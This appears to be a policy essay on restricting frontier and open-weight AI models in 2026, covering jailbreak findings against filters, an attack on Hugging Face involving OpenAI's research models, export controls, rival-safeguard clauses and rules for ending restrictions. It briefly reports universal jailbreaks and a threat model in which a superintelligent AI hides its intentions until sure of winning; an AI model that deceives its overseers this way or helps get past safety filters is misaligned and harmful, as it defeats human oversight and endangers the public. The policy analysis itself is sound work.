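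Anthropic's newer filters are probably better than the ones he faced. Before launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a whole range of harmful requests) for Fable 5 and found none. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. But someone the filters block can go elsewhere without the developer learning who they were. Other closed models may do little to stop them. According to The Next Web, researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

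OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack is an awkward case for both sides. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but those guardrails weren't protecting the research system. OpenAI didn't connect its models with the break-in until a week after the attack ended. The incident shows how much a developer can miss on its own computers without its usual monitoring, but not how well that monitoring works on customers.

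Users who move to an open-weight model may still face some oversight if they run it through a hosting company, which can choose to screen requests and close accounts just as a developer can. Lambert ran GLM-5.2 through one such company, Fireworks, and Willison found nine hosts offering it through a single marketplace. A user who objects to one host's controls can switch to another or run the model privately, as Hugging Face did.

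## Whether governments use the time, and what should end a restriction

A delay could also give governments time to write rules, pay for defences and agree on limits with other countries. Between April and December 2026 the US government acted faster than usual, but most of its measures were voluntary or soon reversed.

On 20 March, the Trump administration published a policy framework that called for faster deployment of AI and for overriding state AI laws (The Progressive, *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared*, 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of position. Officials can't use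 the review to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to take part within days (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026).

The order gave agencies until 1 August to set up the review and the classified tests that decide which models count as high-risk for hacking. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete. On 18 August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) added that the White House would not publish it. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train towards the tests, but it also prevents hospitals from using the results to decide when to prepare.

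The government also intervened directly. Ten days after the order, it placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which it lifted on 30 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed the model. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Status | Time since Mythos Preview |
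|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US order on reviewing models before release | Adopted, voluntary for companies | 8 weeks |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed, then lifted on 30 June | 9 weeks |
| Before 9 July | Request to limit the GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI complied | Up to 13 weeks |
| By mid-August | Detailed framework for the reviews | Complete but unpublished | About 18 weeks |
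| By mid-August | Calls in Congress for urgent action after the Hugging Face attack | Demands only | About 18 weeks |
| September | US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Announced | About 5 months |
| 2 December | NSA advice to speed up the switch to new encryption | Issued | 34 weeks |

AISI's lag of four to seven months is long enough for a president to sign an order, but barely long enough for agencies to carry it out. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*), five days before the agencies' deadline. GLM-5.3's weights came out in the month officials finished the framework. The review therefore came too late to help much with the abilities of Mythos Preview. But it existed by the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and an open-weight match for that model may not appear until 2027. It is too harsh to judge a policy by a single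 lag if the policy will still be in place for the next.

It is harder to say whether the restriction caused any of this. The administration changed its position in the ten weeks after its March framework, and Mythos Preview is a plausible reason. But officials could have learned what the model can do from Anthropic's announcement alone, so the restriction helped only by giving them time to respond before everybody had the model.

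The measures in the table provide little money for defence. The June order covers AI cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), but a president can usually only redirect funds that Congress has already approved. Security staff for a regional hospital would need new money, and getting it usually takes longer than the lag. Even the update to DNA screening rules, which needs little money, is more than a year late.

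A few months of delay help a government much more if it already has a plan. Encryption is the best example of a government using the time well. After Anthropic and OpenAI told officials about the weaknesses, the NSA could act quickly because the new standards already existed and it only had to tell people to adopt them faster.

### Acting before or after the first serious incident

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander argues that campaigning for early limits on open weights would waste political effort, because the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but supports drastic measures once the threat has hurt someone. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident. On this view, people should spend political capital on prevention only when acting after the first incident would be too late.

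Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He thinks hacking doesn't, because although criminals with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, the government would act long before the internet collapsed. He says much the same about biological weapons. Most people who try to use them are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. Anthrax letters would then kill two people instead of one, and he thinks the government would panic and ban everything.

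He thinks the strongest reply is that nobody may attempt a biological attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, because such attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. In that case, the first incident would be enormous.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of attempts. If they happen at random, *n* times a year on average, the chance of none in *T* years is

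$$P_0 = e^{-nT}.$$

Uplift would have to double about nine times to grow from 2x to 1,000x. If it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, that would take three and a half years. Nobody has shown that biological uplift grows at this rate, or even steadily. The chance of no warning during that period is 3% if serious attempts averaged one a year, and 70% if they averaged one a decade.

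Alexander answers that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. If AI raised the rate from one attempt a decade to one every two years, the chance of no warning would fall from 70% to 17%. But an attempt is a warning only if investigators find out that AI helped. That is hard when the model ran on a private machine, and two deaths from anthrax may look like any other crime. The Progressive similarly objects that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself".

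History gives Alexander some support. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that the anthrax letters of 2001 greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet. But some of Bush's senior officials were already pressing for an attack on Iraq, and the FBI later traced the letters to an American. Governments do react to small attacks, but they can target the wrong people. Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make heavy-handed rules more likely, including compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. People who value open weights might therefore prefer modest rules now.

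The events of 2026 fit Alexander's theory only partly. Trump signed the June order before the Hugging Face attack, so governments sometimes act first, though this action was voluntary. The attack and the Black October flaws followed, and the flaws strained emergency security teams, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lambert cites. Yet on 28 October, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) was still discussing how a government might design a licensing system for weights. Alexander could reply that these incidents were too small, but he doesn't say how large the first one has to be, which makes his theory hard to test.

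Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) are more specific in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. On 15 October, working with Harvard's Belfer Center, they published nine predictions that events could prove wrong. They define a major terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Interviewed by Pazzanese (2026) for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper expected the harm to come through hacking, biology or chemistry, the dangers that companies and government institutes already test for. He also expected the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

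The prediction about models covers nearly every model except closed ones with good safeguards. If it is right, good filters work, but they won't prevent the first major attack as long as attackers can use something else. The prediction about methods is less certain. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says no one seems to be planning to systematically measure how models respond to someone who wants help with terrorism in general. If the first attack involves an ordinary bomb, the public may demand new rules for abilities that nobody had restricted.

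The biggest problem with Alexander's view is that a ban after the first incident would not remove the model used in it. Governments could stop developers from publishing the next model, but anyone with a copy of the old one could repeat the attack for as long as it still worked.

### What a government can still control

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints that a technology has to pass through and that officials can reach. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that inspectors track exported goods by serial number. Copies of a file have no serial numbers and cost almost nothing to make.

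Officials have less control over AI at each step from the factory to the user. Few companies make the most advanced chip-making machines, which are too large to smuggle easily. Just Security argues that controls on these machines still cause real delays, though they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Chips are easier to smuggle. Officials can still count them, but counting helps less as training gets cheaper.

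A government can also control a closed model through the company that runs it. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 with an "is informed" requirement, in which officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad, but the order still worked, since Anthropic switched the model off within hours. According to Lawfare, however, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and a day after that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both releases must already have been in preparation, so they weren't a response to the order, but they show how many substitutes an American order can't reach.

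The last useful point to restrict a model's spread is the decision to publish its weights, because one company makes that decision and nobody outside it has a copy yet. American law has mostly left that decision unregulated. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote an export rule for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic for this reason. The rule could still serve its purpose of keeping closed weights from leaving the country, but a developer could avoid it by publishing them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

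After a model is published, officials can order a website to take it down or forbid companies to sell access to it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes banning models that fail a safety review, and quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights are "shared globally in minutes". Peng thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. He slightly overstates this, because fraudsters who can't set up a model themselves would also lose the easy hosted versions, but he is right about people who can. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately tuned to have no safeguards.

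Chinese companies decide whether to publish the strongest open-weight models, so only Beijing can easily control their release. In September, Axios reported that the US and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details.

Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* describes proposals for cooperation from an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, including common safety guidelines, shared information about people who try to misuse models, and emergency hotlines. Common guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the country with the weakest safeguards. But they would need to cover when a company may publish weights, because users who download a model can remove the output filters Chan mentions. Michael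 O'Hanlon, replying in the same collection, warns that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons because computers lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. An agreement to delay publication avoids some of this problem, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. If a rival's actions already posed a serious risk, Anthropic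 "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge how large the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning is sound for an attacker who will try every available model, but much weaker for one who gives up easily. Suppose an attacker picks at random from five well-known AI services and tries only some of them. The table shows the chance of finding a service without a filter.

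| Services without a filter | Attacker tries one | Attacker tries three | Attacker tries all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Once one company has dropped its filter, a second company doing the same makes no difference to the most persistent attacker. But it doubles the chance that someone who tries a single service will find one without a filter, and raises that chance from 60% to 90% for someone who tries three. One company's restriction therefore stops being useful against persistent attackers, such as spies, long before it stops being useful against casual ones, such as teenagers. A company that wants to use its clause should have to show which of these attackers it is worried about.

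OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows a race to weaken safeguards but doesn't prevent one. If every company made and kept the same promise, none could be the first to cut its safeguards to the minimum. But one developer without such a promise is enough to bring the rest down to just above its own level, and that developer could easily be Z.ai or another open-weight developer. The clauses also work poorly when the rival's model is open-weight, because a closed model with almost any filter is more protective than a file that anyone can modify.

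Companies haven't always followed the least careful competitor. Pazzanese reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training its most advanced models over safety concerns. Anthropic paused general release in November, more than two months after GLM-5.3 became downloadable. Both companies had stronger models to protect than anything Z.ai had published, so the clauses gave them little excuse to relax. The pauses therefore don't show whether either company will stay as careful when an open-weight model matches its best.

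### Three ways to end a restriction

Few restrictions begin with a clear rule for ending them. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the government can already test models but has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Without that standard, a company can't tell what it must fix before officials will lift a restriction.

The simplest rule is a fixed date. A hospital that knows in April that a restriction will end on 7 October can plan its work, much as software makers work to disclosure deadlines. But attackers will know the date too, and it stays the same whatever happens in the meantime. A three-month restriction on Mythos Preview would have ended on 7 July, before Kimi K3 came out. A six-month one would have continued for more than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3.

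Setting no end date for a restriction can be worse than setting one. The US restricted exports of encryption software for years before the Clinton administration loosened the rules in 1996. CEPA's *Curbing Code* cites the Center for Data Innovation's view that the restrictions had left innocent internet users abroad less secure and that there was little evidence they worked.

Another rule would end the restriction when attackers have an adequate substitute. This follows from the idea of marginal risk, and it would have made the Fable 5 suspension very short if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that such alternatives made the suspension hard to sustain. Adequacy is hard to judge, however. GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview on CyberGym but not on Epoch AI's index, and a developer that wants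 to sell its model will prefer to be judged on CyberGym. The rule also lets the least careful developer end everyone else's restrictions, and it may end them before opportunistic attackers have an easy tool.

The last option is to end the restriction when defenders reach a target, such as repairing 90% of the serious flaws that a model has found. This ties the restriction to its purpose, but defenders may never reach the target. At the average pace of Anthropic's open-source programme so far, fixing 90% of the flaws it has reported would take almost five years. The pace may well improve, but an open-weight equivalent arrived in less than five months. A restriction that lasted until defenders reached the target would therefore stop very few attackers for most of that time. A developer would also be tempted to choose a target that is easy to measure, such as fixes written, over one that protects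 people, such as fixes installed.

Anthropic used none of these rules for Mythos-level abilities. In June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, it replaced the restriction with a public model that had filters. Its November pause will also end when its filters are good enough. Ending restrictions this way can spare most users a long wait, but it makes the company the judge of its own safeguards. Amazon's researchers got past the filters on Fable 5 within three days of its release.

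A combination of end conditions would avoid the worst failures. The restriction would end when defenders reach their target or when the attackers it is meant to stop have a substitute, whichever comes first. At a fixed interval, perhaps every 60 days, the developer would have to publish its evidence for keeping the restriction or lift it. For a browser that updates itself, defenders might reach the target within weeks. For biology, the target could be years away, so the end of the restriction would depend on when attackers get a substitute, and somebody would have to test open-weight models in a laboratory often enough to notice.
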